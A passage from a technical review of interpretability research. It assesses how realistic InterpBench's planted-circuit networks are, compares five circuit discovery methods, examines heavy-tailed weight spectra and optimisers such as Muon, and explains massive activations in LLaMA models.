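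The other check compares how the networks respond to ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), a circuit discovery method. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces the activation on each connection in turn and deletes the connection if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on every network at a range of thresholds. Each time, they replaced the rejected components' activations with their averages and measured the remaining accuracy. They then calculated how closely each artificial network's accuracy rose and fell with the natural network's across the thresholds.

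The SIIT networks again came closer than Tracr, with an average correlation of 0.80 against 0.57. These averages cover only five tasks, but a comparison of 11 randomly chosen tasks also consistently favoured SIIT. The correlation measures whether two networks lose accuracy at similar thresholds, not whether they compute the answer in the same way.

The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because Gupta and colleagues judge realism by how the networks respond to ACDC and then use the benchmark to rank ACDC against its competitors. This check would miss a network that responds naturally to ACDC but unnaturally to a gradient-based method. The researchers did find unusually small gradients, but they found them separately, by inspecting the models.

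Plain IIT came slightly closer to the natural networks than SIIT in both checks. Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a strong claim, which is fair given the limited data. They suggest that IIT's correlation is higher because it leaves components outside the circuit unrestricted. If so, the penalty SIIT uses to make the known circuit trustworthy also makes the networks slightly less natural.

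### The ranking of five methods

Gupta and colleagues then compared five circuit discovery methods on the 16 main models. Besides ACDC, they tested edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every connection at once by multiplying the change in an activation between two inputs by the gradient of the loss at the original input. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs (ten in this study). Subnetwork probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which parts of the network it can remove without harming the output. One version removes components (node SP) and the other removes connections (edge SP).

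The score was the AUROC over connections. The table's second column gives the probability that ACDC's score on a random task is higher than the other method's score on a random task, so 0.5 means no difference. The last two columns come from Tan and colleagues, who reran the same methods on 16 other models, 15 from InterpBench and one they trained themselves.

| Method | Chance that ACDC scores higher (Gupta and colleagues) | p-value | Median AUROC, all thresholds (Tan and colleagues) | Median precision at true circuit size (Tan and colleagues) |
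|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | – | – | 0.979 | 0.708 |
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 | 0.975 | 0.583 |
| Edge SP | 0.541 | 0.028 | 0.855 | 0.500 |
| Node SP | 0.742 | 0.0004 | 0.848 | 0.500 |
| EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 | 0.960 | 0.600 |

In the original comparison, ACDC clearly beat node SP and EAP but did not differ significantly from EAP-IG. Its advantage over edge SP was statistically significant but tiny, which can happen if ACDC wins by a small margin on most tasks. Gupta and colleagues do appear to have compared the methods task by task, since their smallest p-value, 0.000031, is $2/2^{16}$, the lowest that a two-sided paired test on 16 tasks can give. Earlier work had found ACDC and SP about equally good, so the clear difference from node SP was new.

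The rerun changes the order below the top two. EAP was last in 2024, but its median is now well above both versions of SP. The two evaluations used different models and differed in some details of the scoring. When Tan and colleagues calculated AUROC another way, from circuits of ten fixed sizes, EAP-IG had the highest median and ACDC fell below two of their own methods. Because the ranking depends on the choice of models and on how the curve is drawn, it supports only broad conclusions, such as that ACDC and EAP-IG perform well.

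### Could artefacts have shaped the ranking?

Gupta and colleagues suggest that very small gradients may explain the weak results of EAP and SP. A calculation shows how this could happen to EAP. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and $z$ is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-z})$. If the network is very confident, with $z = 10$, the gradient with respect to $z$ has a size of about 0.000045.

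If swapping one activation reverses the answer, so that $z$ falls from 10 to −10, the loss rises by 10. EAP estimates a rise of 0.0009 because it multiplies the change of 20 in $z$ by the gradient at the starting point. Averaging the gradient at ten evenly spaced points along the way gives the correct value of 10. This matches the original ranking, where EAP did badly and EAP-IG did well.

Small gradients do not necessarily lower EAP's AUROC, however, because AUROC depends only on the order of the connections, and dividing every score by 10,000 does not change that order. EAP's ranking gets worse when the gradients shrink unevenly, for example if a few inputs on which the network is less confident dominate the average. EAP also did well in the rerun by Tan and colleagues on networks from the same kind of training, which is evidence against a general disadvantage.

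The small gradients may not be an artefact in the strict sense. A natural network that had learned the same small task well would also be very confident, and its gradients might be just as small. Measuring the gradients of natural networks of the same size would settle this.

The explanation is even weaker for SP, because edge SP also learns through gradients yet nearly matched ACDC in the original comparison. Node SP has a separate disadvantage because it selects components, while the benchmark scores connections. Gupta and colleagues counted a connection as selected whenever node SP had selected both of its ends, so incorrect connections lower its score even though it never evaluated them.

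The strictness loss may matter more than the gradients, and it probably favours ACDC. SIIT trains a network until swapping activations outside the circuit has no effect on the answer. ACDC looks for connections whose activations it can replace without much effect on the output. SIIT therefore trains the network to pass almost exactly the test that ACDC applies. In a natural network with many small effects, ACDC's result would depend much more on the threshold. ACDC has the same advantage on Tracr networks, where components outside the circuit do nothing, and it scored at least as well there as on SIIT models for most tasks.

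*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method that uses neither interventions nor gradients. It records a network's activations and uses linear regression to predict later components from earlier ones, with a penalty that removes weak connections. On the 16 main models and the indirect-object model, Yin, Wei and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of the best intervention-based methods, with much less computation. This is encouraging for methods that need little computation, but it may partly be another effect of strictness. Gupta and colleagues expect components outside the circuit to become constant on the task's inputs. A component that never varies can't predict anything, so regression would leave it out even if the regression revealed nothing about the mechanism.

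### An answer key for components, a test on connections

All these rankings score connections, but SIIT constrains components. During training, Gupta and colleagues swap the output of a whole head or MLP layer for every later component at once, never for a single connection. The list of true connections comes from the compiled program, and training doesn't force the transformer to use the same ones.

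In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted ten InterpBench circuits for their experiments and ran into this problem. Keeping only the listed connections can cut off contributions that a circuit's components make to the rest of the network. They therefore kept every outgoing connection of every component in the circuit, to reproduce the behaviour of the benchmark's own circuits exactly. This raised the number of connections from 30 to 587 in one model (number 113), and from 9–20 to 72–177 in the others.

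The larger sets surely include many connections that do nothing, so they are not a better reference. The true number presumably lies in between. If a transformer uses a connection that the compiled program lacks, a method scores worse for finding it. This could affect any of the five methods, and researchers could check it by ablating connections the program lacks, one at a time.

### Is InterpBench a worst-case test?

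Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case analysis because they expect any method that fails on it to fail on large language models too. That expectation is difficult to test without knowing the correct circuits in a large language model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that no single combination of method and metric recovers the whole published indirect-object circuit, and that many published circuits fail strict tests.

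Geng and colleagues partly avoid this problem. They ran four methods on InterpBench models and on pretrained language models, requiring each method to return a circuit of a fixed size. They then replaced everything outside that circuit with activations from other inputs and measured how often the answer stayed the same. For the GPT-2 small task of completing a range of years, they instead measured how often the end year was later than the start year. The table shows average percentages for five of their 14 tasks.

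| Network and task | Known or published circuit | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 99.0 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
| GPT-2 small, later year | 99.7 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| InterpBench 45 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 99.7 | 97.8 | 93.9 |
| InterpBench 97 | 100.0 | 25.8 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| InterpBench 113 | 99.9 | 59.1 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 97.5 |

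EAP is weaker than EAP-IG on both GPT-2 small tasks in the table, so its low rank in the original comparison is probably not just an artefact of InterpBench. But its worst failures by far are on two InterpBench models. Someone who had tested EAP only on model 97 would have expected it to be useless on GPT-2 small, but it preserved more than 90% of the behaviour on both tasks there. This counts against the worst-case argument, although preserving behaviour is easier than finding the true circuit. EAP-IG's circuits preserved the answers at least as well as the planted circuit on all ten InterpBench tasks, and better on most, so a high percentage doesn't prove that a method has found the planted circuit.

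Other results from Geng and colleagues fit the idea that InterpBench is relatively easy. Researchers often choose between candidate circuits by their faithfulness, which is how closely the isolated circuit's output matches the full network's. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size found by the same method, and counted how often the more faithful one was worse at preserving answers on new inputs. When the replacement activations came from other inputs, this happened in 8.7% of pairs on InterpBench and 18.0% on the pretrained models. When the replacements were zeros, it happened in 28.9% and 41.2%. InterpBench and the pretrained models also differ in their tasks and candidate circuits, so planted circuits may not be the only cause of the gap.

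Success on InterpBench is also a poor predictor of success on other tasks. Edge SP preserved at least 93% of the answers on each of the ten InterpBench tasks, but only 86% on the indirect-object task and 33% on a task in which GPT-2 small must form acronyms.

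## Heavy-tailed weight spectra in pretrained networks

Gupta and colleagues compared InterpBench's weights with natural ones by histogram, which ignores where in the matrix each weight sits. The weight spectrum depends on those positions. It is the distribution of the squared singular values of a weight matrix $W$, which are the eigenvalues of $W^{T}W$. The singular values measure how much $W$ stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. Networks normally start training with random weights, and random matrix theory predicts the spectrum of a random matrix very precisely, so a clear departure from that prediction is a sign of training.

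### The spectrum of a random matrix

The prediction comes from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, use as their baseline. Take a matrix with $N$ rows and $M$ columns, where $N$ is at least as large as $M$, and fill it with independent random numbers of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/N$. If the matrix is large, its eigenvalues fill the range between

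$$\lambda_{\pm} = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm \frac{1}{\sqrt{Q}}\right)^2, \qquad Q = \frac{N}{M},$$

and their density within that range is

$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{Q}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{\lambda}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the eigenvalues of a square matrix run from 0 to 4, so its largest singular value is 2. A matrix with four times as many rows as columns has eigenvalues from 0.25 to 2.25. These ranges depend only on the shape of the matrix and the variance of its entries, as long as very large entries are rare.

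The upper edge is sharp even in matrices of ordinary size. The largest eigenvalue of a random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix usually lies within a few hundredths of 4, though in a 64 × 64 matrix it can be a few tenths away.

### One planted direction

The simplest model of learned structure adds a single direction to random noise:

$$W = G + \theta\,u v^{T}.$$

Here $G$ is the noise, $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length 1, and $\theta$ is the strength of the planted direction. Suppose $G$ is square with a largest singular value of 2, and $\theta = 3$. The formula that Martin and Mahoney give for this case puts the largest eigenvalue at

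$$\lambda_{\max} = \left(\frac{1}{Q} + \theta^2\right)\left(1 + \frac{1}{\theta^2}\right) = (1 + 9)\left(1 + \frac{1}{9}\right) \approx 11.1,$$

so the largest singular value is about 3.33.

This is more than 3 because the noise also acts on $v$. It adds a vector of length about 1, nearly at right angles to $u$, which gives $Wv$ a length of about $\sqrt{9 + 1} = 3.16$. The rest of the increase arises because $W$ stretches most in a direction tilted slightly away from $v$, towards directions where the noise adds to the stretching.

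A weaker direction, of strength 1.5, appears at 2.17, just beyond the noise, and one of strength 1 or less does not appear. A matrix whose spectrum fits the Marchenko–Pastur law may therefore still contain learned structure, as Martin and Mahoney also point out.

### Shuffling the entries

The same example shows why a histogram of the entries is a weak check. In a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, the noise entries have a standard deviation of about 0.032. If the planted direction is spread evenly over the matrix, it changes each entry by only 0.003 and raises the standard deviation of the entries by less than half a percent. That change would not be noticeable in a histogram, but the largest singular value rises from 2 to 3.33.

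Shuffling the entries into random positions leaves the histogram exactly the same, but the small changes no longer line up, and the largest singular value falls back to about 2.01. Martin and Mahoney shuffle matrices in this way to find out what the spectrum would be if the arrangement of the weights carried no information.

Gupta and colleagues used a measure that gives a divergence of exactly zero between a natural weight matrix and a shuffled copy of it. By that measure, the shuffled copy would look more realistic than their SIIT network, which scored 0.16, even though shuffling the weights would almost certainly ruin the natural network.

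Shuffling a matrix's entries removes a learned spectrum only if none of them is extremely large, because a few enormous entries would produce large eigenvalues wherever they sat. Such entries don't seem to explain the spectra of trained networks. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) reports that the eigenvalues of trained weight matrices are strongly heavy-tailed but the individual weights are not. In compiled matrices, individual entries can produce the spectrum. For example, $W_{OV}$ in the frac_prevs network has a single nonzero weight, so shuffling it leaves the spectrum unchanged.

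### From spikes to heavy tails

Martin and Mahoney examined networks of different ages and sizes, including LeNet5, a small network from the 1990s that recognises handwritten digits, which they retrained for the study. Most of the 500 eigenvalues of its first fully connected layer follow the Marchenko–Pastur law closely, up to an edge at about 3.5. A few lie just beyond the edge, and several clear outliers lie between 5 and 25. This resembles the planted-direction example, with several directions instead of one.

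AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012. Martin and Mahoney could not find a good Marchenko–Pastur fit for its second fully connected layer, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, even when they adjusted both the variance and the shape parameter. The eigenvalues thin out towards the largest ones, so there is no visible edge between noise and signal.

They arranged these patterns into five phases, plus a sixth for networks whose weights were penalized too strongly. The last column of the table includes results from a small version of AlexNet they trained with different batch sizes.

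| Phase | Spectrum | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | Fits the Marchenko–Pastur law | Small AlexNet, batches of 250 or more |
| Bleeding-out | Some eigenvalues just beyond the edge | Small AlexNet, batches of 100 |
| Bulk and spikes | Random bulk with a few clear outliers | LeNet5; small AlexNet, batches of 32 |
| Bulk-decay | Edge starts to blur into a tail | Small AlexNet, batches smaller than 32 |
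| Heavy-tailed | No clear edge | AlexNet; small AlexNet, batches of 2 |
| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues at zero | Small AlexNet, extreme weight penalty |

Martin and Mahoney describe the tail with a single number, the exponent $\alpha$ of a power law $\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$ fitted to the largest eigenvalues. A smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. Under a power law, the $k$-th largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to $k^{-1/(\alpha-1)}$, so the tenth largest is about a tenth of the largest if $\alpha = 2$, about a third if $\alpha = 3$, and more than half if $\alpha = 5$.

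The standard estimate of the exponent uses the $n$ eigenvalues above a chosen cutoff $\lambda_{\min}$:

$$\hat{\alpha} = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_{i} \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}.$$

For AlexNet's three fully connected layers, Martin and Mahoney report exponents of 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02. They also fitted 24 layers from image models and 82 from language-processing models. More than 80% of these layers have exponents between 2 and 4, and nearly all the others have exponents below 6. In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019), a shorter account of the work, they speculate that every large, well-optimised network will have heavy-tailed spectra.

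### The batch-size experiment

Gradient descent usually estimates each step from a small batch of examples. Martin and Mahoney trained the small AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, varying only the batch size, from 2 to 500 images. They ran each setting ten times and pooled the resulting spectra.

As the batches became smaller, the spectrum of the first fully connected layer went through all five main phases, the second layer's went through four, and test accuracy generally improved. Martin and Mahoney conclude that small batches let the network learn finer correlations in the data, which large batches average away, and that this acts as a form of regularisation (a constraint that helps the network handle new examples).

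The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce very different spectra in the same architecture on the same task, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. The learning rate stayed at 0.01 throughout, and a network trained with batches of 2 took 250 times as many steps per pass through the data as one trained with batches of 500. Training accuracy also fell once batches exceeded about 100. The networks with random-like spectra may therefore not have moved far from their random starting weights. Training every network to the same loss, or for the same number of steps, would help separate the effect of batch size from the effect of too little training.

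### Where the tails come from

Martin and Mahoney attribute the heavy tails to correlations at many scales in the data, which training copies into the weights. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* describes this as a popular hypothesis. The hypothesis explains why shuffling matters, since shuffling destroys correlations between weights.

A second explanation attributes the heavy tails to the randomness of small batches. In a simple model, each training step multiplies a weight by a random factor and then shifts it by a small random amount. If the factor is 2 one time in five and 1/2 otherwise, the weight usually shrinks, but occasionally several doublings come close together and make it large. Large values become about four times rarer with each doubling in size, so they follow a power law.

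In gradient descent, the factor depends on the learning rate and on the curvature of the loss for the current batch. Smaller batches and higher learning rates both make the factor vary more, so both should give heavier tails. *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent* (2024) derives bounds on the tail exponent that follow this pattern, and the batch-size experiment is also consistent with them.

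But this argument concerns the values an individual weight takes over time, whereas a weight spectrum depends on the relationships among many weights at one moment. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) shows that individual weights can become heavy-tailed and leaves the proof for spectra to future work. *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (2020) treats heavy-tailed eigenvalues as a sign that the weights are heavy-tailed too. Martin and Mahoney reject that inference, and the finding that the entries of trained weight matrices are not heavy-tailed supports them.

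Heavy tails may not require batch noise. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) trained a small network to imitate a fixed teacher network. Gradient descent on the whole dataset left the spectrum unchanged, batches of 8 gave one spike, and Adam (an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight) gave a heavy tail. The heavy-tailed network generalised best. Raising the learning rate also produced similar transitions when every step used the whole dataset, which removes batch noise.

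*Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) reports that in models studied by Kothapalli and colleagues, large steps on the full dataset first create a spike in the spectrum and later a heavy tail. The 2026 paper adds that networks whose tails appear at step 5 and at step 190 can end up with similar exponents, so the final exponent contains little information about how the tail formed.

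Large steps and learned correlations are compatible explanations for heavy tails, since step size may determine how strongly a network learns the correlations in its data. Batch noise probably contributes in some settings, but the full-batch experiments show that a complete explanation can't depend on it.

### Problems with the exponents

The exponents are less precise than they look. Martin and Mahoney caution that their fitting method works reasonably well only for exponents between about 1.5 and 3.5, but they report 4.48 and 5.26 for two layers of InceptionV3, a later image model.

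The tails are also short. The eigenvalues of AlexNet's first fully connected layer end at about 30, so a tail that starts at 3 would span only a factor of ten, and many curves look like a power law over that range. Martin and Mahoney found that exponential, stretched exponential and log-normal distributions fitted no better than a power law. But in 10 of the 32 image-model layers they list, the best fit was a truncated power law, which falls off faster beyond a certain size. That size is a characteristic scale, which seems to conflict with their claim that heavy-tailed networks have no scale separating signal from noise.

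Assigning a phase also takes judgement. Martin and Mahoney chose many of their Marchenko–Pastur fits by eye. They show that one layer of the small AlexNet has either 9 or 18 spikes outside its random bulk, depending on where one puts the bulk's edge. The term "heavy-tailed" has no fixed threshold either. *Emergent Specialization* (2025), a study of neurons for rare tokens in language models, typically uses it only for exponents below 2, which would exclude AlexNet.

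The link between heavier tails and test accuracy is weaker across architectures than the batch-size experiment suggests. Among image models, AlexNet has a heavier-tailed final layer (exponent 3.02) than ResNet-152 (3.52) or InceptionV3 (4.48), although the two later models are far more accurate. Architectural details also affect the exponent. In the final layer of VGG16, another image model, it is 2.09 without batch normalisation and 3.03 with it.

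Martin and Mahoney suggest that InceptionV3 may not be fully optimised. That is possible, but it needs evidence other than the exponent. They also say a later measure based on their theory does predict trends in test accuracy among large pretrained networks. The exponent may be useful for comparing closely related models, but comparing the exponents of a benchmark transformer and an unrelated language model would be little help in judging their quality.

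### Muon and flatter spectra

The optimiser also affects the spectrum. For years, developers trained most language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, but they have also used Muon, a newer optimiser that works on whole matrices, for large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. At each step, Muon takes the running average of recent gradients, $U\Sigma V^{T}$, where the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, and replaces it with approximately $UV^{T}$. All the singular values of the update are then close to 1, so no direction dominates.

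One way to measure the effect is the stable rank, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest eigenvalue. A random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a stable rank of about 250. Adding the planted direction of strength 3 changes only one of the thousand directions but lowers the stable rank to about 91.

*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) reports that the stable rank collapsed when AdamW trained a small language model on Shakespeare, while Muon preserved it and reached a lower validation loss. In a small image model, AdamW caused no collapse and outperformed Muon. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) compares the attention matrices of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and finds that Muon limits their singular values, while AdamW does not. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) attributes Muon's flatter spectra mainly to the largest singular values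 of the update, because limiting these is enough to keep the weight spectrum stable.

Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *HTMuon*, argue that this flattening holds models back. Their optimiser, HTMuon, raises each singular value of the averaged gradient to the power 0.125 instead of setting it to 1, so strong directions keep a small advantage. Models trained with it had smaller tail exponents than Muon's in most layers. They also had lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

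| Model size (parameters) | AdamW | Muon | HTMuon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 31.85 | 28.80 | 27.88 |
| 135 million | 23.33 | 22.23 | 21.25 |
| 350 million | 16.96 | 16.81 | 16.79 |
| 1 billion | 15.11 | 14.33 | 14.17 |

The comparison between Muon and HTMuon supports the idea that heavier tails are better, at least up to a point. Pang and colleagues also tried giving every update a fixed power-law spectrum, which outperformed Muon but not HTMuon, so part of the gain seems to come from the tail itself. But HTMuon also produced smaller weight norms, which may contribute, and its advantage at 350 million parameters is negligible.

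Models trained with Muon, however, predict text better than those trained with AdamW at every size compared, even though the studies of stable rank and attention matrices suggest that their spectra are flatter. A heavy tail is therefore neither necessary for a good language model nor a reliable sign of one.

Two naturally trained networks with the same data, task and architecture can have different kinds of spectra because one was trained with Muon and the other with AdamW. For a realism check, researchers should therefore train the planted and natural networks with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size. Otherwise they may mistake an effect of the training settings for an artefact of the planted circuit.

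### Spectra of compiled networks

A compiled lookup table has a spectrum unlike any of these. Take the 100-neuron table for two variables with ten values each. Suppose each neuron reads its two values with weight 1 and the constant coordinate with weight −1, so that only the matching pair activates it. The eigenvalues of $W^{T}W$ for the matrix of input weights are then:

| Eigenvalue | Number of times it occurs |
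|---|---|
| 120 | 1 |
| 10 | 18 |
| 0 | 81 |

The compiled spectrum has no random bulk and no smooth tail. Repeated eigenvalues are the clearest sign of compilation, because the eigenvalues of a random matrix tend to be spaced apart and nothing in training would make 18 of them identical. Zeros are weaker evidence, because trained layers can have them too. Martin and Mahoney found that 6 of their 24 image-model layers had a smallest singular value of practically zero, and in the worst case about 15% of the spectrum had collapsed.

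Repeated singular values could also cause an otherwise sound method to fail if it interprets a matrix by examining its singular vectors one at a time. When 18 singular values are equal, any set of 18 perpendicular directions within the corresponding 18-dimensional space is an equally valid set of singular vectors, so the ones the software returns are arbitrary. A trained matrix does not have this problem because its singular values are all different.

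The tail exponent, by contrast, can fail to distinguish a compiled matrix from a trained one. Squaring the six nonzero singular values of $W_{QK}$ in the frac_prevs network and applying the standard formula, with the smallest as the cutoff, gives an exponent of about 1.9. This is close to the 1.95 to 1.98 that Martin and Mahoney report for the heaviest-tailed layers of their image models. Comparing exponents without looking at the spectra would therefore wrongly suggest that a compiled three-line program resembles a large trained network.

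### Spectra of small trained transformers

SIIT networks learn by gradient descent, so their spectra should be much closer to natural ones than Tracr's are. This is hard to check with a tail exponent because SIIT networks are small. In InterpBench's 64-wide indirect-object model, no matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream can have more than 64 nonzero eigenvalues, and perhaps 20 of them would belong to the tail.

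If the tail really follows a power law, the logarithms $\ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})$ follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/(\alpha - 1)$. Treating the $n$ eigenvalues as independent, the average of these logarithms has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives the exponent a standard error of

$$\frac{\alpha - 1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For an exponent of 3 and 20 tail eigenvalues, the standard error is about 0.45. The approximate 95% interval, 2.1 to 3.9, covers almost the whole range where most pretrained layers lie. The formula is only a rough guide, because eigenvalues of the same matrix are not independent and the choice of cutoff adds further uncertainty. By the same formula, a standard error of 0.1 would require 400 tail eigenvalues. Researchers could get these by training 20 networks from different random starting points and pooling their spectra, much as Martin and Mahoney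 pooled ten runs.

A simpler and better check for small matrices is to shuffle each matrix many times, record the largest eigenvalue of each shuffled copy, and count how many of the original eigenvalues exceed all of those. Researchers can then compare the counts, and the stable ranks, between SIIT networks and natural networks of the same size. Unlike a histogram, this would detect whether SIIT arranges the weights unusually. For example, if the strictness loss confines the computation to a few components, matrices inside the circuit might have larger outliers than their natural counterparts, while those outside might stay close to random.

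Neither kind of network is likely to have a heavy-tailed weight spectrum. LeNet5 learned its task almost perfectly with a spectrum made up of a random-looking bulk and a few spikes, and Martin and Mahoney suggest that other small research models may be similar. Fine-tuned model organisms are easier to compare with large networks because they inherit the spectrum of a full-sized pretrained model, apart from any changes from fine-tuning.

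## Massive activations and outlier dimensions in language models

Massive activations are a few enormous values in the residual stream. They appear only when a network processes an input, whereas researchers can compute a weight spectrum without running the network. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found massive activations in a wide range of pretrained models. One of their main examples is LLaMA2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023.

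### Four numbers in LLaMA2-7B

At each layer, LLaMA2-7B's residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, so a ten-token sentence has about 40,000. Their median magnitude is about 0.2, but in one example the four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477.

These massive activations occur in only two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. A text without a full stop or line break has two of them, both at the first token. The massive activations appear abruptly in the output of the second layer and stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32. Sun, Chen and colleagues count an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median.

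The values also hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. Both therefore vary by only about 5.5%. To find out whether the model needs them, Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote them once, at the layer where they first appear:

| Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
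|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting at most four massive activations to zero reduces the model to guessing, which would score about 40% on these five tasks. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero has no effect. The massive activations thus carry almost no information about the input, but later layers depend on them. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe them as biases, constant terms that the model adds regardless of the input.

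### Outlier dimensions

Two years earlier, Tim Dettmers and colleagues had described a similar phenomenon, outlier dimensions, which they called outlier features. An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is large at many tokens, whereas a massive activation is a value at one token and one coordinate. Dettmers and colleagues required a coordinate to exceed 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues also required it to do so in more than 90 of 100 sequences. By this standard, LLaMA2-7B has ten outlier dimensions and LLaMA2-13B has 25, none of which has massive activations.

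A network can have outlier dimensions without massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found no massive activations in MAE, an image model, but its activations in dimension 927 are large at every position.

Both phenomena attracted attention because they interfere with quantisation, which saves memory by storing numbers at low precision. An 8-bit format has about 250 evenly spaced levels. If those levels have to span −2,557 to 2,557, they are about 20 apart, and a typical activation of 0.2 is rounded to zero.

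### How one layer writes the spike

In LLaMA2-7B, the massive values come from a single MLP layer, the one in the second layer of the model. LLaMA's MLP layers differ slightly from the simple kind, because each neuron multiplies two readings of its input. If $h$ is the normalised token vector, $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the two sets of input weights of neuron $i$, and $w_{ki}$ is its output weight for coordinate $k$, the layer adds to coordinate $k$

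$$\sum_i w_{ki}\;\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot h)\,(u_i \cdot h).$$

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, examined the tokens that acquire massive activations in this layer and found that SiLU changes little for them. Each neuron then simply multiplies two readings of $h$, so the output grows with the square of the input. In the affected coordinates, one direction $s$ accounts for nearly all of the sum:

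$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta.$$

Here $d$ is the width of the stream (4,096), $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$, and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant that differs between coordinates. A vector in a random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/4,096, so a token with a cosine of 0.9 would get an output about 3,300 times as large as the random vector's average. The affected coordinates share nearly the same direction $s$, so they become large together and in a fixed ratio.

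The first token reaches this direction because it can attend only to itself, so each early attention layer applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token of LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary in first position, 99.65% of them produced massive activations. The share was above 98% in each of seven Llama and Qwen models. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so these layers transform them in a similar way.

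Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this account. They checked six models and found that SiLU leaves its input roughly unchanged only in LLaMA2-7B. The first token's vectors before and after SiLU have a cosine similarity of 0.97 in that model, but only 0.30 in QwQ-32B. Mao and colleagues trace the spike to a single coordinate of the MLP layer's input, which they call the gating channel.

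In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the gating channel is coordinate 894. In one example, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between about −0.8 and 1.0 at the remaining tokens. Every other coordinate of the first token was below 2 in magnitude. Mao and colleagues fed the MLP layer random vectors and found that moving the largest entry into coordinate 894 produced massive activations, while moving it into coordinate 0 or 1742 did not. They also prove that if the value $x$ in one channel is large enough, the output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector. In this model, the output weights of a single neuron make up nearly all of that vector, and they already have the shape of a massive activation.

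In both accounts, the output grows with the square of the input and has a fixed pattern. The accounts would agree about LLaMA2-7B if the direction $s$ lay mostly along that model's gating channel, coordinate 310, which would be easy to check. For the other models, Mao and colleagues' account is probably better because it doesn't depend on SiLU being inactive.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen3-4B, where the spike appears in layer 7. The normalisation just before the MLP also amplifies the first token more than others, though the MLP accounts for most of the amplification. Qwen3-4B adds no special beginning token, so the first token differs from text to text, but after layer 7 its vector points in nearly the same direction for all the inputs the paper compares.

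### The weights behind the spike

Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, looked for the weights responsible for massive activations. In Llama-3-8B, they picked the five neurons with the largest activations in the layer that produces the massive activations. These neurons have 40,960 input weights, about 0.0005% of the model. Setting those weights to zero raised the average perplexity on three text collections from 8.2 to 122.7 and lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 39.4%. Setting the input weights of all the other neurons in that layer to zero instead raised perplexity only to 21.0 and lowered accuracy only to 71.0%.

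Oh and colleagues conclude that pretraining concentrates on these few weights. A simpler explanation is that their intervention is a form of zero ablation. It removes a constant that every later layer depends on, and the model fails for the same reason LLaMA2-7B did when its massive activations were set to zero. The result therefore doesn't show that the five neurons store more knowledge than others. Replacing the neurons' outputs with their averages would distinguish the two explanations, and the LLaMA2-7B results suggest this would do little harm.

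### From the spike to an attention sink

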